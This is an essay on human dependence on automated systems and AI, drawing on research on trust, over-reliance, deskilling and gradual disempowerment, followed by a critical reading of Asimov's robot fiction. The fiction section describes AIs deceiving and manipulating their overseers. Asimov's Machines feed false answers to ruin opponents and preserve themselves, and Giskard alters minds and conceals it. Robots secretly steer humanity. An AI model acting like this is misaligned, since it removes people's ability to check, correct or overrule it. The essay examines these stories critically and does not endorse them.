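# Human dependence on automated systems: between refusing machines and relying on them completely

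## What does it mean to depend on a machine?

People depend on an automated system when they can no longer easily do without a machine that carries out tasks people once did or could do. The machine may be an autopilot, a program that reads medical scans, a payroll system or a chatbot. Psychologists and engineers first studied how people work with such machines in cockpits, on ships and in factory control rooms. Much of the recent research is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

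One worry about automated systems is that people will refuse useful machines out of fear. The opposite worry is that people will rely on machines so heavily that nobody can judge them, overrule them or manage without them. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had written stories about both by 1950, and governments now face both when they decide which machines to ban or buy and which skills to keep people trained in. Everyday speech is little help in understanding either worry, because it treats "trusting", "relying on" and "depending on" a machine as the same thing.

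### Trust, reliance and dependence

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver in a strange town trusts her satellite navigation in this sense when she expects it to find her hotel. She does not know the way and will be late or lost if the route is bad.

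Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a machine produces, or of letting it act. A driver relies on her navigation system when she turns left because the screen shows a left turn, whatever she feels about the system.

People's trust in a machine often does not match their reliance on it. Lee and See explain this with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, though other factors can intervene along the way. The driver may trust the device but leave it off for a two-mile trip because typing in the address is more trouble than it saves. Or she may distrust it but follow it anyway because it is dark and she has no map. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise observe that people sometimes have to rely on advice from an AI system they do not much trust. Asking people how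 much they trust a machine is therefore a weak way to find out whether they use it well.

In July 2026 a 78-year-old driver from Poland followed his navigation into the Bavarian Alps. The road narrowed to a steep footpath, and his Volvo came to rest on a wooden footbridge above a stream, where rescuers secured it with ropes. Interia's headline, *Polak zaufał nawigacji. Jego auto zawisło nad potokiem w Alpach*, attributes the accident to trust ("A Pole trusted his navigation"). That may be right, but other people could observe only that he relied on the navigation, and he may equally have had doubts and seen nowhere to turn round.

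Dependence is reliance that someone can no longer end quickly or cheaply, because the skills, staff or alternatives are gone. Suppose the driver in the strange town moves there. After ten years of using a navigation device every day, she owns no map and has never learned how the streets connect. Her neighbour grew up in the town and uses the same device to avoid traffic. On an ordinary day, they trust and follow their devices equally. If both devices fail, the neighbour gets home a little later than usual, but the driver may not get home at all. Because the difference only shows when the devices fail, dependence is hard to see in normal use. It is greater the longer it would take, and the more it would cost, to do the task another way.

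Alternatives affect dependence as much as skills do. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) draws on Emerson's 1962 theory that one party's power over another grows as the other depends more on what it controls, and shrinks as the other finds alternatives. An alternative can be a second machine. A driver with two rival navigation apps depends very little on either company, but she may still depend heavily on satellite navigation, since losing the satellite signal would disable both apps.

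Not all researchers use the word this way. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software engineers, defines dependence as a useful tool becoming part of daily routine. It describes this as usually reversible and not a problem in itself, and distinguishes it from addiction, which involves compulsive use despite harm. Many other definitions are clinical. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) found that these poorly fit the young adults surveyed, because those who called themselves dependent on chatbots did not score as dependent on existing scales. Respondents described a mixture of constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks. The stricter sense is based on what would be lost by stopping, and leaves aside habit and compulsion. It suits questions about what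 happens when a machine fails or someone needs to overrule it and, unlike a clinical definition, can apply to a hospital or a government as well as a person.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers still classify mistakes in reliance with a scheme from 1997, in which Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk influence use, but Parasuraman and Riley thought it was hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

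Misuse, or over-reliance, means relying on a machine where its limits make that unwise, so that the operator stops monitoring it properly or makes a biased decision. The term does not imply bad intent. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

Disuse is the opposite failure, neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms. A warning system might catch 99% of real faults and sound wrongly in only 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, then 1,000 checks will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. False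 alarms outnumber true ones because faults are rare, which the system's designers failed to take into account. An operator who has learned to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times in eleven, but will miss the real fault.

Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate tasks or introduce automated systems without proper regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A delivery firm that takes the maps out of its vans and penalises any driver who departs from the route on the screen would be abusing automation. If one of its drivers later follows a bad route into a river, investigators who look only at the driver will identify the misuse but not its cause. Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, which makes it the most useful part of their scheme for assigning blame.

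Most current research prefers the plainer terms over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is following a machine when it is wrong or unsuited to the task, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a machine when it would have done better. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, match these terms to misuse and disuse, and add that over-reliance is usually unintended. One mechanism they and others cite is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

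Raees and Papangelis set quite a high standard for avoiding the two errors. On the definition they favour, reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Consider a navigation system that picks a good road 98 times in 100, and a driver who cannot tell in advance which two routes will be bad. She does best by following it every time, but she will then over-rely twice, and by this standard her reliance is mere compliance. It seems harsh to call this her mistake, and more accurate to say that the arrangement has a gap, because nobody is in a position to catch the two bad routes. The driver in the Alps, by contrast, had evidence that the route was wrong, because the road was narrowing.

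Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also describe trust as having specificity, meaning that a person can trust one function of a machine but not another. A driver whose trust in her navigation system is right on average might still end up on a footbridge if she trusts it as much on mountain tracks as on motorways.

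None of the four terms covers dependence. Parasuraman and Riley define use as voluntary, and dependence makes it less so. Dependence can also exist without any error. A hospital may use its computers without mistakes and still be unable to run for a day without them. Over-reliance can likewise occur without dependence, as when a tourist trusts a navigation app too much within minutes of installing it and deletes it the same evening. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish over-reliance, which they describe as single failures of judgement, from a lasting pattern they call overdependence. They argue that either can occur alone or contribute to the other.

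### A person, an organisation, a society

For an individual, dependence is mainly a matter of skill. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. A driver who relies on her phone for directions may be unable to find her way home when it dies. Less obviously, she may also lose the ability to recognise an absurd route, because judging a route takes some of the same knowledge as planning one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of competence as a foundation of personal autonomy, because people need to understand and deliberate to form their own judgements and act on them.

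Ibrahim and colleagues concede that few people need regret getting slower at mental arithmetic, since calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They worry about language models because the skills at stake, such as reasoning and writing, are broad, and the models are not reliable enough across them to make up for the loss. That argument depends partly on how good the models are, so it will weaken if they improve. But people also use critical thinking to judge everything else, including the models, so losing it would still be a concern. Little technical research addresses these risks. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling.

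Personal dependence can be obvious. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes people who compulsively consult a chatbot about work, law, parenting and whether to shower or eat first, dismiss other sources of help, and become acutely distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Dependence can also be mistaken for a preference. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for cases where someone prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided, and denies or plays down the loss. The paper calls someone who has given up the same skill and knows it a rational delegator. That seems a fair judgement of the choice, but the rational delegator is equally unable to do the task when the machine stops working.

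An organisation's dependence concerns its ability to carry on. Every driver at the delivery firm may be able to read a map, but if the addresses, delivery times and loading order exist only in the routing software, the vans stay in the yard when it fails. The firm is dependent even though its drivers are not. Stopped work is easy to see, but a firm may also carry on with nobody able to check what the machine produces, as in the hospital departments that Ibrahim and colleagues imagine, which reduce human oversight as they reorganise their work around AI. Changing suppliers can be as hard as working without the software, particularly when the firm's records cannot be moved to a new system.

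Often, many organisations buy the same machine, and a single fault then affects all of them. In a small example from navigation, *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (Carscoops, 2026) describes one driver's error that closed a railway line, whereas *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes a software fault that misdirected many drivers and led to days of serious traffic problems.

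When a society depends on machines, its people risk losing their say over its direction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Citizens steer economies and states deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If machines come to do most of that work, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have little reason to care what its citizens want. In Emerson's terms, people have held power over their institutions because the institutions depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this dependence could end while people still depend on the institutions.

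This kind of failure might be hard to recognize. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, output grows fast and people live well, but fewer and fewer decisions depend on what they want. In the severe version, people struggle to afford land, energy and food. The argument rests on the large assumption that AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and on the claim that competition would push aside anyone who held back from using it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious about the step from delegation to disempowerment. They argue that delegation alone does not disempower people as long as they keep real decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

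Dependence can also spread from one of these settings to another. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill when they expect a machine to take over the task, even before the machine arrives. A firm that trains no junior staff this year has no measurable loss at first, but it may have no senior staff to fall back on in ten years.

### Refusal, full reliance and the middle path

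People who disagree about depending on machines tend towards one of three positions, each of which a reasonable person might hold. Refusal means keeping machines out of a task, or a whole class of tasks, however well they perform. Someone might choose this because some dependence may be impossible to undo, and nobody can be sure beforehand which machines will create it. Full reliance means handing the task over completely and letting the human ability to do it, or to check it, lapse. Someone might think that once a machine is clearly better than people, human corrections will spoil good decisions more often than they fix bad ones, and that unused skills are expensive to maintain. The middle path is to use machines widely while people keep the ability to judge them, overrule them and manage without them. Someone might prefer this because it seems to offer most of the benefit while letting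 people correct mistakes.

Refusing machines and relying on them completely are policies, and to treat them as errors would assume what has to be shown. Under-reliance is a mistake by definition, but a refusal may turn out to have been wise. Similarly, full reliance on a calculator is hardly over-reliance. Few people hold one position about all machines. The same person may give up long division without regret, object to software that sentences defendants, and want a trained pilot sitting beside the autopilot.

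The middle path requires the most upkeep. It needs human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, correct, overrule or stop the machine. It also needs a fallback, a tested way of carrying on when the machine is unavailable or people have stopped trusting it. Both take time and money even when nothing goes wrong. Supporters of the middle path also usually hope for complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone, but this may be true only for some tasks.

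## What do Asimov's robot stories say about refusing robots and relying on them?

Isaac Asimov wrote his first robot story in 1939 and was still adding to the series in the 1980s. He imagined one society that restricts robots, one that depends on them almost entirely and several in between. The stories aren't evidence of how real people would behave, because Asimov decided how they turned out. But he explored the consequences of each arrangement at length, and he changed his mind often enough that readers can compare his different views.

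### Robots that do not rebel

In "The Story Behind the Robot Novels" (1983), an introduction to later editions of *The Caves of Steel* and *The Naked Sun*, Asimov describes reacting against the many stories he read as a boy in which robots destroyed their makers. One model for these stories was Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which an industrialist builds artificial workers to free people for a life of leisure, and the workers wipe out humanity. The usual moral was that some knowledge is forbidden. Asimov thought that if knowledge was dangerous, the answer was wisdom, not ignorance. Fire and speech were dangerous from the start, he wrote, and people would not be human without them.

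He therefore thought of robots as engineering devices with safeguards built in. In December 1940 he and his editor, John W. Campbell, began to put the safeguards into words, and these became the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let a human being come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

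In practice the Laws can conflict, and their strength varies. In "Runaround" (1942), an engineer on Mercury casually tells the robot Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. The pool is dangerous to Speedy, and his makers have strengthened his Third Law because he was expensive. The casual order gives the Second Law only a weak pull, so Speedy runs in circles at the distance where the two pulls cancel out. Without the selenium the engineers will slowly roast. One of them breaks the deadlock by walking into danger himself, which triggers the First Law. *What's a Little Monotony?* (Hay, 2020) notes the awkward implication that the force of an order can matter more than the official ranking of the Laws.

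The SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac* treats the early stories as a series of puzzles about loopholes in the Laws, which is a good reason not to read the Laws as an engineering proposal. They are useful here because they remove the most obvious argument for refusing robots, since a robot that obeys them will not turn on its owner. Most of the problems in Asimov's societies arise while the robots are working roughly as their makers intended.

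### Earth restricts robots and still needs them

*The Caves of Steel* (1954) takes place some three thousand years from now. Eight billion people live on Earth in enclosed Cities, while the Spacers, descendants of early emigrants, live in luxury on fifty other planets. Spacers use robots heavily, but Earth keeps robots out of most of public life. Elijah Baley, a New York detective, has to investigate a Spacer's murder with his partner R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks exactly like a man.

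The opening pages contain a good argument for Earth's restrictions. A simple robot called R. Sammy has taken over the errands of Vince Barrett, a bright and popular young man. Barrett now works on a delivery line at the yeast farms and is desperate to get his old job back. R. Sammy is not very good at the work. He stands blankly at Baley's desk until Baley tells him to go away, because the police commissioner, Julius Enderby, forgot to order him back to his other duties. Enderby did not want the robot either, but someone put it in his department and he has to use it for something. Using a robot this way is close to what Parasuraman and Riley mean by abuse of automation.

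Enderby warns Baley that better robots could do both their jobs. Baley knows what losing his would mean, because his father lost his professional rating when Baley was small. On this Earth, a person's rating decides whether he gets a seat on the moving roadway at rush hour, how he eats and whether he has a washbasin at home. It would be hard to call Barrett's or Baley's objection to robots irrational.

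Crowds have smashed robots in Berlin and rioted in Shanghai. A movement called the Medievalists longs for the simpler life before the Cities. Enderby affects its tastes, wearing old-fashioned spectacles and watching the rain through a window he had put into his office. Baley finds this foolish. He reflects that people once moaned about gunpowder and the steam engine, and that in a thousand years they will be moaning about the robot brain. Hay has more sympathy for the Medievalists because City people must eat prescribed food at fixed times in huge communal kitchens.

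Enderby turns out to be the murderer. He is secretly a Medievalist, and he meant to destroy Daneel but shot the robot's designer by mistake. To keep the Spacers from finding his gun, he needed someone to carry it across the open country outside New York. City people have spent so long indoors that hardly any could face the walk, so Enderby sent R. Sammy, who did not know what the gun was for. The novel's most determined opponent of robots thus relies on one to walk outdoors, which people on Earth used to do without thinking.

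In *The Naked Sun* (1957), Earth's people keep robots out of their offices but live on what robots produce outdoors. Baley thinks bitterly that the fear of open spaces shuts people out of their own farming and mining areas, which robots run. This is dependence in the strict sense, because people could take the work back only if they could bear to go outside.

In *The Caves of Steel*, Han Fastolfe, a Spacer roboticist who befriends Baley, estimates that the old open cities could live for about a week on their stores. New York could have lasted a day when it first became an enclosed City, he says, but now it could not last an hour. He is talking about supplies of every kind, of which robot labour is only one part. Earth's rules usefully protected some clerks and policemen, but they gave the Cities no fallback.

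Earth in these two novels is also not a fair test of refusing robots. A society whose people could still farm and mine might have done much better without them, but Asimov did not write about one in either book.

### Solaria and the cost of being served

Earth's government sends Baley to the planet Solaria to investigate another murder and to look for weaknesses in a powerful rival. Solaria has 20,000 people and many thousands of robots for each of them, which do all the work. Solarians live on vast estates, alone or with a spouse, and talk to one another through projected images, a practice they call "viewing". They find it repugnant to be in a room with another person. One of them compares the feeling to expecting the touch of something slimy.

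The robots' loyalty protects the Solarians less than they think. Household robots destroy the evidence by tidying up after the murder. A poisoner later tricks robots into putting poison in the drink of Hannis Gruer, the planet's head of security, while Gruer is talking to Baley by image. All Baley can do is call on Gruer's robots to save him. The poisoner is Jothan Leebig, a roboticist who wants to put robot brains into warships without telling them that other ships carry people. The First Law would then not stop them from firing. When Daneel comes to arrest him, Leebig mistakes him for a human and kills himself to escape his presence.

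Baley tells his superiors that the Spacers' robots, small populations and long lives look like strengths but will prove to be weaknesses. His main reason is that Solarians have stopped cooperating. Because they can get everything from robots, they don't need neighbours, and so they have nobody to correct or add to their ideas. Solaria's one sociologist, who taught himself the subject, has never heard of a whole branch of it that exists on Earth. Baley adds that a small population produces few new ideas, and that someone who expects to live for three centuries has a great deal to lose by exploring.

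This argument doesn't depend on a robot breaking down, which makes it more interesting than the usual story of a servant that fails. But Baley went to Solaria to find weaknesses, and the ones he found matter mainly in a contest with other societies. Many Solarians like how they live. Gladia Delmarre, the murdered man's wife, is the exception, and she emigrates. Asimov also leaves it unclear how much of the isolation to blame on the robots. They made it practical, but Solarians themselves decided to keep their numbers tiny and to teach children to avoid company.

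Baley also criticizes Earth, calling it a Solaria turned inside out, whose people have shut themselves away from the Galaxy rather than from one another. Asimov returned to Solaria in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set many thousands of years later. By then the Solarians have altered their bodies so that each can have children alone, and they are thoroughly satisfied with the result.

### Forgotten skills

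Asimov also wrote stories about what people forget when machines do their thinking for them. In "The Feeling of Power" (1958), nobody can do arithmetic without a computer until Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician, studies the design of old computers, works out how they multiplied, and teaches himself to do it on paper. When he demonstrates this to generals and a politician, they suspect a trick at first and have to check his answers on a computer.

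Earth is at war, and neither side can win because their computers counter each other. The generals realize that people who can calculate could steer missiles, and that people are more expendable than computers. Aub, who had hoped to help humanity, kills himself when he learns of the plan. At his funeral Shuman, the programmer who discovered him, works out that nine times seven is sixty-three and enjoys doing it without a machine.

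No computer in the story makes a mistake, and nobody seems to have suffered from the loss of arithmetic. The harm comes when people relearn it. Asimov does show two problems with losing the skill. Nobody could tell if the computers went wrong, and people no longer knew the skill had existed, so they could not have decided whether it was worth keeping. Shuman's pleasure in doing a sum suggests that people may also value the skill for reasons unconnected with getting the answer.

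"Profession" (1957) describes a way of living with this kind of dependence. Nearly everyone learns a trade from tapes that imprint knowledge directly on the brain. Officials tell a young man, George Platen, that his mind cannot take the tapes, and they send him to what he believes is a house for the feeble-minded, where he has to learn from books. He gets out and watches a friend lose an important contest because the friend's tape did not cover a newer model of instrument. It doesn't occur to the friend to study the new model himself. George eventually realises that somebody has to make the first tape on any subject, and that the house is for the few people who can.

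So a small group keeps the ability everybody else depends on. This takes much less effort than training everyone, and in the story it works. But it requires officials to deceive the people they select, on the theory that a truly original mind will see through the deception. It also leaves the great majority unable to judge what is on their tapes.

### The Machines and their opponents

Asimov's fullest treatment of reliance on machines is "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). Four giant computers, called the Machines, direct the economies of the world's four Regions. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines are robots bound by the First Law, and people follow their advice because it is good.

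Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small faults. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a mercury mine at Almaden in Spain is falling short, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. He asks for someone to check the Machines and learns that no human being can. Mathematicians designed a robot brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated this until they had the Machines after ten steps. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

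Byerley visits the officials who run the Regions. Ching, in Shanghai, admits that his job is largely a sinecure because the Machine does the work. Waste in his Region is a little under a tenth of one per cent of output, but Byerley points out that it was once nearer a thousandth of one per cent. Ngoma, whose Tropic Region is booming, calls the Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without, though they would progress more slowly. Szegeczowska, in Geneva, is content for Europe to be a quiet appendage of the North, as Greece was under Rome. Mackenzie, in Ottawa, insists that the Machine is only a tool. He says it cannot replace the experts who grade cotton by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, because nobody knows what they are sensing and so nobody can turn it into data.

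All four are confident, for quite different reasons. None of them has tested the belief, though Ngoma may be right that his Region could manage alone.

Byerley then finds that the people connected with the faults belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a machine. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines' advice by ignoring it. He wants to ban the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they do not belong to it.

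He explains this to Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot behaviour, who tells him that his plan will fail because the Machines allow for disobedience. Each time an executive departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine adds the departure to its data. Suppose a steel director always makes a tenth more than the Machine recommends. If the world needs 1,100 tons from him, the Machine will recommend 1,000, and he will make the right amount by disobeying.

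Calvin reasons that if neither bad data nor disobedience can explain the faults, the Machines are causing them on purpose. The Machines serve humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity. The greatest likely harm is economic chaos, and its most likely cause is somebody destroying the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves first, which they do by gently removing their opponents from positions of influence. Vrasayana, a member of the Society, has lost his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor and taken a lesser job there. Other members have lost control of the mercury mine, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of their industry.

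The worst case is Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal. Part of his works caved in, and his superiors blamed his calculations. He swore that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. His superiors checked by putting his figures through the Machine again. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth and the Machine had given him a false answer, but they had no way to check except by using the Machine itself. He lost his position because he relied on it. Nobody died in the cave-in, though the Machine would have had to predict that with great confidence before giving the false answer.

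Byerley is appalled that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one. She says people were always at the mercy of the weather, wars and economic forces they did not understand, and now at least the Machines understand them. She adds that people don't know what is ultimately good for them. It might be a pastoral life with fewer people, or a society of rigid castes, and the Machines will take humanity there without saying so, because people would fight the change. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

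They agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about whether being well looked after can make up for not deciding. Byerley is horrified that human beings are no longer in control, though a few minutes earlier he was ready to suppress the Society himself and accept some loss of civil liberties. Byerley may not be human himself. In an earlier story, "Evidence" (1946), a political rival accuses him of being a robot, and nobody ever disproves it.

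Calvin is right that the Machines have ended war and that their opponents have lost jobs but not lives, and Byerley has no better plan. Her comparison with history is weaker. People could not control droughts or slumps either, but the Machines, unlike a drought, predict people's efforts to resist them and arrange for those efforts to fail. People could also argue about a slump afterwards and change the law, whereas the Machines allow for such arguments in advance.

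She also has no way to find out if she is wrong. She calls her theory a guess, though one based on a lifetime with robots. But she treats every error, silence and ruined career as a sign that the Machines are acting for the best. A faulty Machine, or one with slightly wrong aims, would have looked the same to Byerley. The story doesn't settle whether better machines should ever have the final decision in reality, but it shows how much people would have to take on trust if they did.

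Asimov returned repeatedly to human dependence on machines. In "Franchise" (1955), a computer called Multivac works out the result of an American election after questioning a single voter, who ends up proud of having exercised his rights. In "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975), a man wrecks the computer that runs the world after winning its trust. His companions, who had all talked of wanting freedom, stare at him in silence, and he asks whether this isn't what they wanted.

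According to *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012), a post on a science fiction blog, the Machines later phase themselves out because they judge self-determination to be the greatest human good. People get their independence back, but the Machines make that decision for them.

### Carbon and iron

*The Caves of Steel* contains the closest thing in Asimov's robot stories to a plan for a middle path between refusing robots and relying on them completely. Fastolfe and his allies call it C/Fe, after the chemical symbols for carbon, the basis of human life, and iron, which stands for robots. Daneel explains that it means a culture that combines the best of both on equal terms, and that the stroke shows that neither has priority.

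Fastolfe wants this because he thinks both existing societies are stuck. Spacers are rich, healthy and too comfortable to settle new planets. People on Earth are numerous and energetic but afraid to go outdoors, and they hate the robots that could help them start again elsewhere. If they emigrated with robots, they might found societies without either fault. Fastolfe even sees a use for the Medievalists, whose longing for soil and open air could turn into a wish to farm another planet.

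The Spacers' methods do not match the equality of the slogan. Fastolfe gives Baley a drug that makes him more open to suggestion while explaining the plan to him. Daneel plants the idea of emigration in a Medievalist under arrest. At the end, the Spacers agree not to prosecute Enderby for the killing if he promotes colonisation among his fellow Medievalists. All three come to accept a partnership between humans and robots, but none does so after a free and open argument.

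In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), Baley goes to Aurora, Fastolfe's home, where people have plenty of robots but still meet, quarrel and hold political debates. The main quarrel is over who should settle the rest of the Galaxy. Kelden Amadiro, head of Aurora's Robotics Institute, wants Aurora to do it alone, using robots that look and behave like people. Fastolfe wants Earth to have a share. Only Fastolfe knows how to build such robots, so he is the obvious suspect when somebody destroys the mind of one.

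Baley clears him and forces Amadiro to compromise. He then discovers that the culprit was another robot, Giskard, who can read and alter minds. Gunn (2023) writes in *The Robots of Dawn by Isaac Asimov* that Giskard acted to protect the robot's creator. Giskard also wanted to stop Amadiro from examining this robot to learn how to build humanlike ones. Giskard lets Baley remember the truth but makes him unable to tell anyone. The people of Aurora believe they have settled the Galaxy's future through politics and never learn that a robot removed one of the options.

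In *Robots and Empire* (1985), set two centuries later, people from Earth have overcome their fear and are colonising planets again. These Settlers work without robots, and they are overtaking the Spacers. According to *Isaac Asimov thought originally*, this is because robots protected the Spacers so well that they came to avoid the dangers and discomforts of a new planet. On Solaria, the people have vanished from view and only the robots seem to remain.

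The Settlers' descendants go on to fill the Galaxy with an empire that has very few robots. This looks like a victory for refusal, but the Settlers have help from two robots, Daneel and Giskard. Amadiro plots with an ambitious assistant, Levular Mandamus, to destroy Earth by making its crust radioactive. The robots try to stop him, but the First Law forbids them to harm him. They work out a rule that would override it, the Zeroth Law, which says that a robot must not harm humanity as a whole or stand by while it comes to harm. Calvin attributed almost exactly the same rule to the Machines in a story published 35 years earlier.

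Under this law Giskard tampers with Amadiro's brain. He then allows Mandamus to go ahead with a slower version of the plan, which will make Earth uninhabitable over many decades. Giskard believes that people will never spread properly through the Galaxy while they have Earth to cling to. The strain of harming people for an uncertain benefit destroys his own brain. Before he dies he passes his power over minds to Daneel.

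The Zeroth Law is much harder for a robot to apply than the First. A robot can usually see whether a man is about to fall off a ladder. To know whether humanity will be better off without Earth, it would have to forecast centuries of history and decide what counts as better. David Langford, reviewing the book in the magazine *White Dwarf* in 1987, summed up the new law as the end justifying the means and was surprised that Asimov did not seem even mildly worried by it. Giskard's death suggests that Asimov saw some of the difficulty. But nobody in the book asks the people of Earth whether they agree, and the robot's decision turns out to be right.

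### Did Asimov recommend a balance?

Robots take people's jobs in *The Caves of Steel*, although many readers find Asimov's robot books reassuring. A University of Michigan course page on the novel concludes that his robots are fundamentally good, do not threaten human jobs and will help bring a better life for all. The novel does end with Baley and Daneel as friends, but it begins with Vince Barrett losing his job to R. Sammy, and Enderby's warning that detectives will be next is entirely believable. Horace Gold, the editor who suggested the book, had proposed an overpopulated world in which robots take people's jobs, with a detective whom a robot will replace if it solves the case first.

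Asimov's introduction is weaker evidence that he favoured balance than it first seems. He recalls that *The Caves of Steel* has many humans and few robots, and *The Naked Sun* the reverse. In 1958 he began a third novel, set on Aurora, where the balance would be "neither overweighted in the direction of the human" nor in that of the robot. He gave up after four chapters because he had become more interested in writing non-fiction, did not feel able to handle the love story, and could not balance the human and robot mixture equally. When he wrote *The Robots of Dawn* 25 years later, he said that it had no connection with the earlier attempt.

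Asimov was describing the proportions of a setting and his trouble with a plot, so the passage is poor evidence either that the middle path cannot work or that he recommended it as a policy. A novelist can fail to finish a book about something possible. His remark about wisdom and ignorance is closer to a statement of principle, but it rules out only refusing to learn about a danger. A person could follow it and still decide, after learning a great deal, to keep robots out of the police.

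The plots support more than one answer. Baley and Daneel work well as partners, and C/Fe is the most attractive plan proposed in the books. Yet C/Fe never gets a proper trial, and the Settlers succeed without robots. Even so, the robots Giskard and Daneel help the Settlers from behind the scenes, and *Foundation and Earth* reveals that Daneel has continued to guide human history in secret for some twenty thousand years. He still does not trust himself to judge what is good for humanity, so he arranges for a human to make the final choice. People in these books have often lost the ability to overrule robots, and most do not know that robots are making decisions for them.

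In Asimov's "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a robot company wants to overcome the public's refusal to have robots on Earth. It builds two robots that can judge which human beings most deserve to be obeyed, and so hands over the one judgement that kept robots under human control. The two suggest starting with small, harmless robot birds and insects to get people used to robots. Left alone together, they agree that superficial differences such as metal and flesh should not count, and that they themselves are the human beings who most deserve obedience.

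Critics disagree about how to interpret the stories. James Gunn, in an earlier study that Hay quotes, argued that readers go wrong when they care more about what happens to the robots than to the people. On that view, the novels are about human choices, and the robots test them. Adam Roberts, whom Hay also quotes, finds the robots often more humane than humanity, which would make it less troubling that they end up in charge.

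Hay thinks that Asimov's people and their technologies have shaped each other for so long that neither makes sense alone, so he rejects the idea of two sides that could be in or out of balance. He points to how ordinary the technologies are to the characters. Baley steps between moving roadways without thinking, and would probably miss his step if he did think. Hay gives Enderby's spectacles as an example of a technology that has become part of a person. His argument usefully corrects the Medievalists, who imagine that people once lived without such things.

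Enderby's dependence on his spectacles differs from humanity's dependence on the Machines and Daneel. He can tell at once when his spectacles have stopped working, and an optician can replace them, whereas nobody can check the Machines or knows what Daneel has done. Relying on spectacles can still do harm when there is no spare. Enderby dropped and broke his just before the murder, so he could not tell the robot from its designer, and afterwards he ordered three pairs.

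## What do other stories add about banning machines and surrendering to them?

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who have given up machines and can still feed themselves, a case Asimov never wrote about. The narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a country of healthy, good-looking people with excellent orchards. One of its main roads runs along the bed of an old railway. The Erewhonians keep their surviving engines in museums and want to add the narrator's watch to the collection.

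### Banning machines before it is too late

Centuries earlier, a professor had persuaded the country that machines would eventually supplant people. In his treatise, "The Book of the Machines", he argues that since conscious creatures appeared on an Earth that once had no life, another kind of mind could appear too. He adds that nobody can say where consciousness begins, since even a plant may close on a fly and ignore a raindrop. He admits that machines have little consciousness now, but notes that they have changed enormously in a thousand years, while animals and plants change slowly.

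He then answers the objection that machines cannot breed and exist only to serve. Red clover cannot breed without bees, and people help engines reproduce as bees help clover. Many people spend their whole lives tending machines. Machines can go from servants to masters without rebelling, because people gain from each improvement and the steps are too small to notice. He says that if people lost every machine, and the knowledge of how to make more, they would die out in six weeks. The professor concludes that people should destroy all the machines they can still spare.

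The last part of this argument, that it gets harder to stop depending on machines the longer people wait, would hold even if no machine ever became conscious. But his claim that people would die out within six weeks without machines proves less than he wants. He counts knives and clothes, which nobody proposes to give up, as machines, so the claim is weak evidence of how much harm losing steam engines in particular would do.

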